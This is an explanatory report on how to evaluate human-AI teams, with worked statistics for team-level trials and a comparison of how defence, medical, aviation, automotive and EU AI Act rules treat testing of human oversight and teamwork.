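With three teams in each group, no result can be significant at the usual 5% level. With four, as in the Finnish trauma trial, a result can be significant only if every team in one group does better than every team in the other. If the evaluators test two main outcomes and lower the threshold to 2.5% to allow for this, no result can be significant with four teams in each group.

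Some outcomes do belong to individuals, such as each person's trust rating or awareness score. But members of a team share the same experience and influence each other, so their answers tend to be alike. The usual correction is:

Effective number of people = number of people ÷ [1 + (team size − 1) × within-team correlation]

If the within-team correlation were 0.3, the 180 people in Bienefeld and colleagues' teams of four would provide as much information as 180 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.3), or about 95, independent people. The 0.3 is an assumption, and evaluators should estimate the correlation from a pilot study. At 0.1 the effective number would be 138, and at 0.6 it would be 64. Treating all 180 as independent when the correlation was 0.3 would make the confidence intervals too narrow. It would also inflate test statistics, so a z-value of 2.5 (p = .01) would be about 1.8 (p = .07) after correction.

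Adding people to each team helps less and less as the team grows. If the correlation between teammates' results is 0.3, a team of any size gives no more information than 3.3 independent people. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* gives the example of a trial with 15 groups on each side and a correlation of only 0.05, which has at most a 62% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%, however large the groups are.

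According to *Permutation‐based multiple testing corrections for P‐values and confidence intervals*, earlier research suggests that standard statistical methods are biased with seven groups on each side but have little bias with 14 or more. Tests based on listing the possible allocations are exact with any number of groups.

If treatment times vary between teams with a standard deviation of four minutes, the hospital needs about 29 teams in each group, or 58 teams and 232 people in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a three-minute difference. Having every team first treat some patients without the AI would show which teams were faster to begin with. If those times had a correlation of 0.6 with the later ones, the hospital could adjust for them and would need only about 19 teams in each group.

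### Which studies can be combined

A hospital that can't recruit 38 teams may want to combine its results with published ones, but it should read those studies closely. In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 86 papers on human-AI teaming, selected from a list of 419. Based on their titles and abstracts, 74 of the 86 had seemed to be core evidence about people working with AI. After reading the full texts, the researchers reclassified 36 of those 74 as not belonging in that category.

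The word "team" was a poor guide to what the papers had studied. Team-level terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination" described the outcomes or claims in 14 of 27 studies of pairs and 20 of 23 studies of several people working as peers. Only 20 of the 86 papers said who could see the AI's output. Most of the others established that people could see the AI, but not whether its output went to one person or to everyone. This is a serious gap because a private hint and a shared screen can affect a team very differently.

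Shi and colleagues propose five checks before anyone combines two studies. The last column applies them to the hospital's test.

| Check | Question | Hospital's test |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who can accept, reject or override the AI's output? | The senior doctor has the final say |
| Expertise | Who is expected to know what? | Nurses know the patient, doctors choose the treatment |
| Stability | Do the people work together once or repeatedly? | A new combination each shift |
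| Visibility | Who sees the AI's output and how others respond to it? | All four members |
| Stakes | What consequences does the study itself involve? | None for patients, who are simulated |

The outcomes also have to be measured at the same level. A study of one endoscopist with an AI and a study of an intensive-care team could both report better performance, but only the intensive-care study would be evidence about coordination between clinicians.

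These counts describe the 86 papers and not the whole field, because Shi and colleagues picked papers to cover different arrangements. A keyword search assigned the outcomes to levels, so a paper about a pair could count as using team-level terms because it mentioned "collaboration". Before the lead researcher settled disagreements, one pair of coders agreed on the type of arrangement in only 9 of 16 papers, and another pair in only 7 of 15.

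Nobody has yet shown that studies which match on all five checks give more consistent results, and requiring a full match might leave reviewers with almost nothing to combine. They could instead require the outcomes to be at the same level, keep pairs and multi-person teams separate, and test whether the other differences affect the results. They shouldn't leave this sorting to a language model that reads only abstracts. In four trial runs by Shi and colleagues, two models identified 11 to 13 of the 23 multi-person teams. Even when all four runs agreed on the type of arrangement, they differed from the full-text classification 34% of the time.

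### Simulation, field trials and practice

Simulation lets evaluators plant dangerous errors without hurting anyone and give every team the same patient. But the simulated AI has to behave like the real one, because one that answers instantly and clearly will make teamwork look easier than it is. Shaikh and Eppich want it to copy the real system's delays, failures and ways of expressing uncertainty. They also call for studies that follow trainees into practice to see whether their skills carry over.

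Wards have interruptions, missing blood tests and several patients who need help at once. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for kidney injury that performed well on stored data but worsened outcomes when a hospital used it. There is still little evidence from the field. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a November 2026 review, found 13 reports on AI that met its definition of agentic, only two of which evaluated nurses working with the AI in live care.

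Armies also have to choose between simulated and live tests. The gunnery study used a simulated range, while Brewer, Baker and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, measured team trust in crews during live-fire exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado.

The hospital could use simulation first and then run the AI silently on its wards, recording its warnings without showing them to staff. This would show how often the AI is right about local patients. Next, the hospital could introduce the AI to one group of wards at a time, in random order, and compare wards that have it with wards still waiting. If the same emergency team covers both kinds of ward, habits it forms with the AI may carry over to patients on wards without the AI. Using several hospitals with separate teams would give a cleaner comparison.

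Practice can distort the results when the same teams work both with and without the AI. If every team works without the AI in the morning and with it in the afternoon, and teams get three minutes faster by getting used to the simulator, a useless AI will seem to save three minutes. Starting half the teams with the AI balances this out. It doesn't correct for lasting effects of the AI itself, such as a team that stops watching the monitors closely and doesn't resume after the AI is removed. Testing separate groups of teams, one with the AI and one without, avoids this problem but requires more people.

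New users may also improve or become complacent over the following months. Bienefeld and colleagues' participants had months of experience with their ventilator, but nobody has that with a new AI, so the hospital should repeat part of the test after six months of use.

### When an update calls for a new test

An update that makes an AI more accurate can make the team less accurate. Imagine the hospital's AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Staff have learned where it tends to fail, and they catch 80 of its 100 errors without overturning any right answers, so the team gets 980 cases right. An update then fixes 60 errors and introduces 30 new ones, so the AI is now right in 930 cases. Staff still catch 80% of the 40 remaining old errors (32), but only 20% of the 30 new ones (6). The team now gets 968 cases right, 12 fewer than before.

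The hospital should therefore run every new version on stored cases and check which answers changed as well as the total. The National Academies' 2023 report similarly recommends that the Air Force test retrained models under both old and newly observed conditions. The amount of further testing can depend on what changed.

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| Same warnings on all stored cases | None beyond the stored cases |
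| Different warnings on some stored cases | Clinicians review each change, and a few teams work through the new errors |
| New display, new recipients or new rules on overriding the AI | A new test with whole teams |
| New kinds of patients | A silent run on the wards, then a test with whole teams |

A hospital can follow such a scheme only if it knows when the AI changes. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, recommend that Pentagon testers check whether a programme has a documented procedure for replacing a model and, if it doesn't, ask to see someone retrain and redeploy the model during live testing.

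### The objection that team tests are too slow and costly

Developers may object that no hospital can do all this for a system that changes every month. The full test needs 232 people for half a day each, or about 930 hours of clinicians' time. If the simulation suite can handle two teams a day, the sessions alone take 29 working days, and someone still has to code the videos. *Influence of sociodemographic factors on expert-rated non-technical skills in trauma team simulations* notes that such simulations are costly. By the time the hospital has its results, the vendor may have replaced the model twice, and patients will have gone without an AI that might have helped them.

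The objection is valid for full tests of every version. Evaluators have proposed several cheaper methods, but each covers only part of what a full test covers.

Staged testing runs the quickest checks first. Replaying stored cases takes only hours, and versions of the AI that pass go on to a small test with teams. A small test can reveal gross failures but can't establish safety. If none of eight teams follows a planted error, the true rate at which teams follow such errors could still be as high as 31% (the upper 95% confidence limit).

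Simulated users are faster still. Hofmann simulated 270,000 decisions for every version of the AI, but chose the artificial physicians' traits in advance. A hospital would need to find out what those traits are in its own staff. Language models can imitate users more flexibly, although the simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' trial were a poor match for real ones. Simulated users can help evaluators pick the scenarios most likely to cause trouble, but evaluators shouldn't use them to decide whether an AI passes.

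Monitoring after release uses real staff and patients at little extra cost. The hospital can log response times and overrides, much as some makers of automated vehicles record the moments when the AI and the driver disagree. It should also review a random sample of cases in which the team and the AI agreed, since both may have been wrong. With 200 warnings a month, a rise in overrides from 20% to 30% would probably show up within a month. Changes in the number of missed patients take longer to detect because misses are much rarer. If the AI normally misses two patients a month and an update doubles that to four, the hospital can't be sure from one month's count, because even without the update about one month in seven would have four or more misses. Monitoring also detects these errors only after they have affected patients.

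Running the full test during existing training sessions can reduce its cost. Bienefeld and colleagues recruited all 180 participants from the hospital's yearly simulation training, which took place during working hours. A hospital that already trains its emergency teams this way could plant AI errors in the sessions and would mainly pay for scenario design and analysis.

The objection also depends on monthly updates, but a hospital can ask the vendor to keep one version in place for six months and can test the next version before switching. The hospital would get improvements later, but staff would have time to learn where the AI fails. Urgent security fixes would be an exception, and the hospital could replay the stored cases to check whether a fix had changed any warnings.

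## What authorities require in medicine, defence and transport

For hospitals, the team test described above would be mostly voluntary. Among the main texts in the three sectors, only a Pentagon manual explicitly requires the people it covers to evaluate human-machine teaming. Medical regulators have endorsed testing the human-AI team but mostly ask for tests of individual users. Aviation authorities have written detailed advice on teamwork with AI, while the binding rules for cars deal with one driver and one vehicle.

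These texts are not equally binding. A regulation or a military directive binds those it covers. Guidance describes one way to comply, and a developer can usually propose another. A reporting guideline lists what researchers should include when they publish a study, and only journals enforce it.

### The Pentagon's binding manual

DoD Manual 5000.101 has applied to AI-enabled and autonomous military systems since December 2024. It sits under Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the general policy on operational testing. Under the manual, every programme's test strategy must include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming. The Department of Defense also requires testers to evaluate:

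- the tasks that the people and the system share, and what might stop them from succeeding
- how usable, accurate and fast the system is
- how well users can predict and interpret its actions, including when it goes beyond its expected limits
- whether there is confidence between the user and the system
- whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm
- how effective and suitable the human-machine teaming is in operation

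Testers can cover several of these items with the prediction questions and planned failures described earlier. The manual has no pass marks, so each programme has to set its own.

The list is weaker on trust and workload. It covers users' confidence in the system but not whether that confidence is justified, so a crew that trusted an unreliable drone could produce a good result. It defines workload as the amount of work the system can handle, although another paragraph calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of the operators. It also has no item on how people treat one another, such as whether a junior soldier contradicts a commander who has accepted the AI's advice.

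A programme could therefore cover most of the list by testing one operator at a time. The Pentagon also requires realistic conditions, with ordinary operators and an end-to-end mission, which should mean testing the whole crew when a crew will use the system. To satisfy both the list and this broader requirement, a programme would need a written teaming plan and results from whole crews of ordinary operators in missions where the AI sometimes behaves unexpectedly.

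The manual's largest gap is that it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, a list from the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, has entries up to July 2026 and shows no amendment. The department is giving three million military and civilian staff access to commercial language models. General testing law and policy can still apply to a system built on such a model, but the specific duty to plan a teaming evaluation does not.

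### The Pentagon's advice to testers

The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2024), announced four testing frameworks in May 2024, covering the AI model, human-systems integration, integration with other systems, and operational testing. The human-systems framework, dated April 2024, lists 13 concepts for testers to consider. CDAO emphasises users' trust, users' mental workload and the AI's transparency. The framework isn't binding, and its drafters acknowledged that the 13 concepts were insufficient for evaluating true teaming, so a tester who covered them all could still lack evidence on how several people and an AI coordinate.

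In February 2025, the Pentagon's developmental testers issued the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*. It recommends actions for various human-systems concepts and names calibrated trust and human-machine teaming as critical areas to test. Testing these areas during development is useful because, if crews can't predict what a robot will do, engineers can still change the robot or the way the crew will use it.

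According to the guidebook, comprehensive testing is also no longer feasible for many AI components. Small changes in the input can alter a model's output, and engineers change the system so often that results from one test may not apply to the next version. The first edition mostly left generative AI for later editions. In September 2025, the Department of Defense (2025) added a guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems. Both guidebooks contain advice for government testers and don't require a programme to test human-AI teams.

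### Fewer people to check the tests

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational tests of the Pentagon's major weapons and wrote the binding manual. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified the cuts by saying that the office had redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons.

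*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, examined the effects. The totals from its breakdown by unit fell from 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025 to 30 in June 2025, then rose to 45 in January 2026. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), which cites the same audit, gives the starting figure as 126. The initial cut was therefore 66% or 76%, depending on the baseline.

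The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 but 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes were removed because they had finished testing, merged or ended, so staff cuts don't explain the whole drop. The office also oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on a fast-track route for new weapons as of February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff told the auditors that the armed services might use fast-track routes to avoid testing requirements.

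The office also lost expertise when the order ended its support from contractors at the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose researchers had developed the TOAST trust questionnaire and the framework of capability, interaction and performance. For about two months, staff had no access to the institute's central store of test data. Some also had to oversee weapons outside their field.

GAO concluded that the cuts raise the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. It didn't identify a case where this had happened, which is some reassurance, but an office with fewer staff is also less likely to find one.

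Outsiders now have less chance to check for themselves. By 31 July 2026, the Pentagon had removed the testing office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to Senator Warren's office. The Pentagon says its cuts to the testing office save money, while critics expect costly mistakes (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Congress has required the Pentagon to request enough money for the testing office to do its legal duties, and Senator Warren's office argues in its letter that the Pentagon isn't doing so.

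Policy has also shifted towards speed. In January, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that lists test and evaluation among possible "blockers" and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board could presumably waive the duty to plan a teaming evaluation, because that duty comes from a manual, but it could not waive the operational tests that Congress requires for major programmes.

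The strategy also calls for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release. That leaves almost no time to test them with whole teams, although the strategy promises continuous field experiments and feedback from operators within days. It proposes to judge AI systems by their effect on missions and by how much people use them. Heavy use shows that people rely on an AI, but it doesn't show that their reliance is justified.

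Allied rules put more weight on responsibility. JSP 936, the directive on dependable AI that Britain's Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, makes named senior officials responsible for AI in their parts of the organisation. NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use call for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and for the ability to disengage a system that behaves unexpectedly. The NATO principles are commitments among governments and do not include a procedure for testing a crew.

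### Medical devices and individual users

US regulations require makers of most higher-risk medical devices to validate the design by showing that the device meets users' needs in its intended use. Since February 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has based its quality rules on the international standard ISO 13485, which also requires manufacturers to consider usability.

The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors describes how to test whether people can use a medical device safely. The manufacturer first identifies critical tasks, which could seriously harm someone if a user does them wrongly or not at all. It then recruits at least 15 people from each group of users and has them do those tasks with the finished design in realistic conditions. Observers record errors and near-errors, and interview the participants about what went wrong. The manufacturer must explain each serious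 error and show that it has reduced the risk as far as possible.

Fifteen people are enough to find common problems. If a flaw causes one user in ten to make an error, the chance that at least one of 15 participants makes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. But the guidance treats the individual user as the unit of testing, and a device that passes with every individual can still fail when a team uses it.

In a test of the invented hospital's AI, which warns of deteriorating patients, fifteen nurses each open a warning and read it correctly. Fifteen doctors each receive the same information and choose the right treatment. The manufacturer records 30 successes without ever observing a nurse pass a warning to a doctor. On the ward, the nurse may assume that the doctor has seen the warning, or may mention it so hesitantly that the doctor ignores it. Neither failure can occur when each person is tested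 alone.

Adding a colleague to the test would help only if the evaluator also counted each team as one unit. If the manufacturer tested 15 pairs of one nurse and one doctor and every handover succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18% (the upper 95% confidence limit). The guidance allows such a test but doesn't make it a routine expectation.

The FDA has a separate tradition of reader studies for AI that marks suspicious areas on scans. In these studies, radiologists judge the same cases with and without the AI. This measures joint performance better than a usability test does, but the studies usually involve one radiologist at a time, so they can't show what happens at a consensus meeting.

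Under US law, certain software that advises health professionals is exempt from medical device rules if the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. It relies on professionals to check the reasoning when they can, and the experiments with planted errors cast doubt on whether they do.

### The medical texts that mention a team

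In October 2021, the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator jointly published ten principles for developing medical devices that use machine learning. The seventh principle is to focus on the performance of the human-AI team instead of the model alone. Another is to test devices in clinically relevant conditions, including use by that team. The principles are advisory and do not specify a test method, sample size or pass mark.

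The principles also leave "team" undefined. Since one person and one AI count as a team, a developer could satisfy the seventh principle with a good study of individual radiologists using the AI. Such a study would be a real improvement on testing the AI's accuracy alone, but it would not show whether the AI changes how much a doctor listens to a nurse.

DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline that Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, covers the first small studies of an AI in live patient care. It has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones. Researchers should report how they trained the users, how often users agreed with the AI and why they departed from its recommendations. They should also report usability, learning curves, malfunctions and errors.

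A researcher can satisfy DECIDE-AI with a complete and honest report, even if the AI is useless. The guideline improves the evidence available to a hospital but does not specify how much is enough. It also lets researchers choose the participants, so a study of clinicians working separately can meet every item.

### Aviation's advice on shared awareness

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by its relationship with the user. Level 1 AI assists a person. Level 2, which EASA calls human-AI teaming, is divided into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the AI does tasks assigned to it in advance to help the user reach a goal. In collaboration, the user and the AI work towards a shared goal, communicate, and adjust who does what as the situation changes.

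EASA sets objectives for these levels. A collaborating AI should be able to build its own picture of the situation, support the user's picture and help maintain a shared one. For an AI that proposes routes to an air traffic controller, an applicant could use SAGAT questions to compare the controller's picture of the traffic with the AI's data and the aircraft's true positions. The applicant could then check whether the AI had told the controller about any important differences.

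The concept paper is guidance. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and opened them to comment. Both documents mainly cover the relationship between an end user and an AI, so a test of two pilots who disagree about the AI's advice would go beyond their core objectives.

Older binding rules partly fill that gap. When EASA certifies a large aeroplane, the manufacturer must show that trained flight crew can use the cockpit equipment safely and manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make. The minimum crew size must take account of each member's workload. These rules do not mention AI, but they apply to cockpit equipment whatever software it runs.

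European air traffic rules are broader still. A provider that changes its "functional system", meaning its people, procedures and equipment, must first assess the safety of the change. The assessment covers the parts being changed and how they interact with everything else. If a centre introduced an AI that took over one controller's task, the provider would have to consider the effect on the colleagues who used to coordinate with that controller. The rule doesn't prescribe a team experiment, so the provider could use analysis, simulation or both.

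### What cars must do before handing back control

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without constant supervision by the driver. It binds manufacturers in the countries that apply it. The United States doesn't apply it, and its federal safety standards contain no equivalent rule on requests for the driver to take over.

The car has to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over. It looks for at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected two within the last 30 seconds, it must warn the driver. If the warning gets no suitable response for 15 seconds, the car must request a takeover. If the driver still hasn't taken over after at least ten more seconds, the car begins a manoeuvre to minimise the risk, such as slowing to a stop. It can begin that manoeuvre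 at once if there is a severe failure.

In the slowest case, the car could therefore travel for 55 seconds or more after the driver falls asleep before it begins to stop, covering about two kilometres at 130 km/h. The car drives itself in the meantime, so the delay is dangerous only if something happens that the automation can't handle.

Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in experiments, though drivers may need much longer to regain steady control. The signs of availability are also poor evidence that a driver understands the traffic situation, because a driver who blinks and moves their head may not know what is on the road.

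To win approval, a manufacturer needs evidence that the car monitors the driver, asks the driver to take over in time and stops safely if nobody responds. This evidence is mostly about the car, and approval under the regulation doesn't depend on how well a representative sample of drivers takes back control after a long period of automation. UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that assist a driver who remains responsible throughout, similarly requires the car to monitor the driver's engagement and escalate its warnings.

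Both regulations are written for vehicles with a driver in the seat, so they are a poor fit for robotaxis. Remote staff answer requests from a whole fleet of these vehicles, and the main risk may be that requests have to wait in a queue. UN negotiators have worked on a wider regulation for automated driving, built around a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. A manufacturer could include the remote staff in that argument.

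### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, reject or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

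None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline, and postponed these duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage and safety components in road traffic management
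- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, including medical devices

The dates are fixed and don't depend on when technical standards are ready. A system already on the market before its date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hospital could therefore keep using an older diagnostic AI that never had to meet Article 14. The amendment softened a separate duty to train staff in AI generally, but Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that users of high-risk systems must still ensure that the people overseeing those systems are competent. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) traces this duty to Article 26.

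The Act will affect medical AI most directly. It exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes. EU lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write rules for cars and aircraft, but Article 14 doesn't apply directly to either.

No harmonised standard under the EU AI Act yet explains how to test human oversight. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explained in July that the postponement was meant to give Europe's standards bodies time to publish the standards. Existing usability standards help test an interface, but a person who easily finds the override button may still accept wrong advice.

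Until a standard defines what counts as evidence of effective oversight, a provider might offer a manual, a training course and a working stop button. Stronger evidence would be a test that gives overseers a mix of right and wrong outputs and reports how often they reject each.

The Act requires more than one person only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera to a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate checks stop one reviewer from copying the other, but the Act doesn't require anyone to measure how often both miss the same error.

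### The sectors compared

| Text | User | Unit tested | Team factors measured | Stage of testing | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoD Manual 5000.101 | Military operators | System and operators in a mission | Predicting the AI, confidence, response to surprises | Operational testing and service | Binding, but excludes generative AI |
| Pentagon framework and guidebooks | Military operators | Mostly the user and system | Trust, mental workload, transparency, teaming | From early development | Advice |
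| FDA human-factors rules | Clinicians and patients | Individual user | Errors in critical tasks | Before sale | Validation binding, test method advice |
| US-UK-Canadian principles | Clinicians | Human-AI team of any size | Joint performance, interpretability | Development and clinical testing | Advice |
| DECIDE-AI | Clinicians | Chosen by researchers | Agreement with the AI, usability, learning | First live use | Reporting guideline |
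| EASA concept paper | Pilots and controllers | End user and AI | Shared awareness, communication, division of tasks | Design and approval | Advice |
| EU air traffic rules | Controllers | People, procedures and equipment | Interactions affected by a change | Before the change | Binding |
| UN Regulation 157 | One driver | Car and its driver monitoring | Driver availability, response to a request | Vehicle approval | Binding where adopted |
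| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Assigned overseers | Not specified | Understanding, automation bias, ability to override | Before sale and in use | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

The binding texts tend to specify what a product must do or which subjects an assessment must cover, while the advisory texts give more guidance on teamwork. In most of these cases, a developer who meets only the binding requirements can therefore reach the market without measuring how colleagues work together when the AI is in use.

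### The case for mandatory team testing

Supporters of a mandate can argue that voluntary advice has had little effect. In 2022, the National Academies committee found that developers often skipped established human-systems methods. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) listed weak emphasis on human-AI teaming among the Air Force's shortcomings. Both findings predate the Pentagon's newer manual and guidebooks, so they don't show that these documents have failed.

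Manufacturers also have an incentive to avoid team tests. One that tests its AI with 38 emergency teams spends more than a rival that tests only standalone accuracy, and it may have to disclose that the AI slows the teams down. If every manufacturer had to run the team test, running it would no longer be a disadvantage.

Buyers also cannot infer from technical scores how well people and AI will work together. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that measures of an AI module or system may not correlate directly with performance in operation. If Uber had been required to test the car and operator together, the tests might have exposed the company's weaknesses before the Tempe crash.

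### The case against

The most serious objection is that, as the National Academies committee reported, there is limited research and guidance on evaluating human-AI teams, especially at the limits of what the AI can do. A regulator that made one trust questionnaire compulsory today might fix a weak measure in law for a decade, and vendors would learn to raise the score. Supporters can use the same finding to argue that nobody will develop better methods until regulators ask for them.

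Cost is also a problem. The full hospital test needed 232 people to detect a three-minute difference. A large manufacturer could afford that, but a small one might leave the market. The result also might not apply to a hospital where nurses have more authority or the warnings go to different people. Manufacturers can reasonably argue that they don't control how a hospital organises its staff.

Delay can also lead to deaths. The Pentagon says in its strategy that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", and the same argument applies in medicine. Suppose a new AI has a 90% chance of saving 100 lives a month across a health service and a 10% chance of causing 100 deaths a month through a flaw in how teams use it. A compulsory test takes six months and always finds the flaw if there is one.

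The delay leads to 0.9 × 6 × 100 = 540 deaths on average. Without the test, a flawed AI leads to 0.1 × 100 = 10 deaths a month on average until someone notices the flaw. The test is worthwhile only if the flaw would otherwise stay hidden for more than 54 months. If the chance of a flaw is 30%, the break-even point falls to 14 months.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on how quickly ordinary monitoring would find the harm. A hospital would soon notice if an AI crashed, but it might take years to notice that nurses had stopped raising doubts, because unspoken doubts don't appear in any log. The case for testing before release is strongest for flaws that monitoring would be slow to find, and weakest for an AI that a hospital can introduce gradually and switch off easily.

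### A narrower mandate

Even without requiring a full trial for every update, regulators could start by making every developer disclose whether it tested individuals, pairs or multi-person teams, who saw the AI's output, and what happened when the AI was wrong. Disclosure would take little effort and would stop a vendor from presenting a study of radiologists working alone as evidence about a clinical team.

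Compulsory testing of whole teams makes most sense where a developer's safety case relies on other people, such as a second reader, a co-pilot or a pool of remote staff, to catch dangerous errors. The developer should have to show that they catch these errors in practice. The regulator could require planted errors and representative crews without prescribing a questionnaire.

Such a mandate would need staff to enforce it. The Pentagon is already required to plan teaming evaluations, but since the cuts to its testing office, a programme could submit a plan with little detail and expect few questions.
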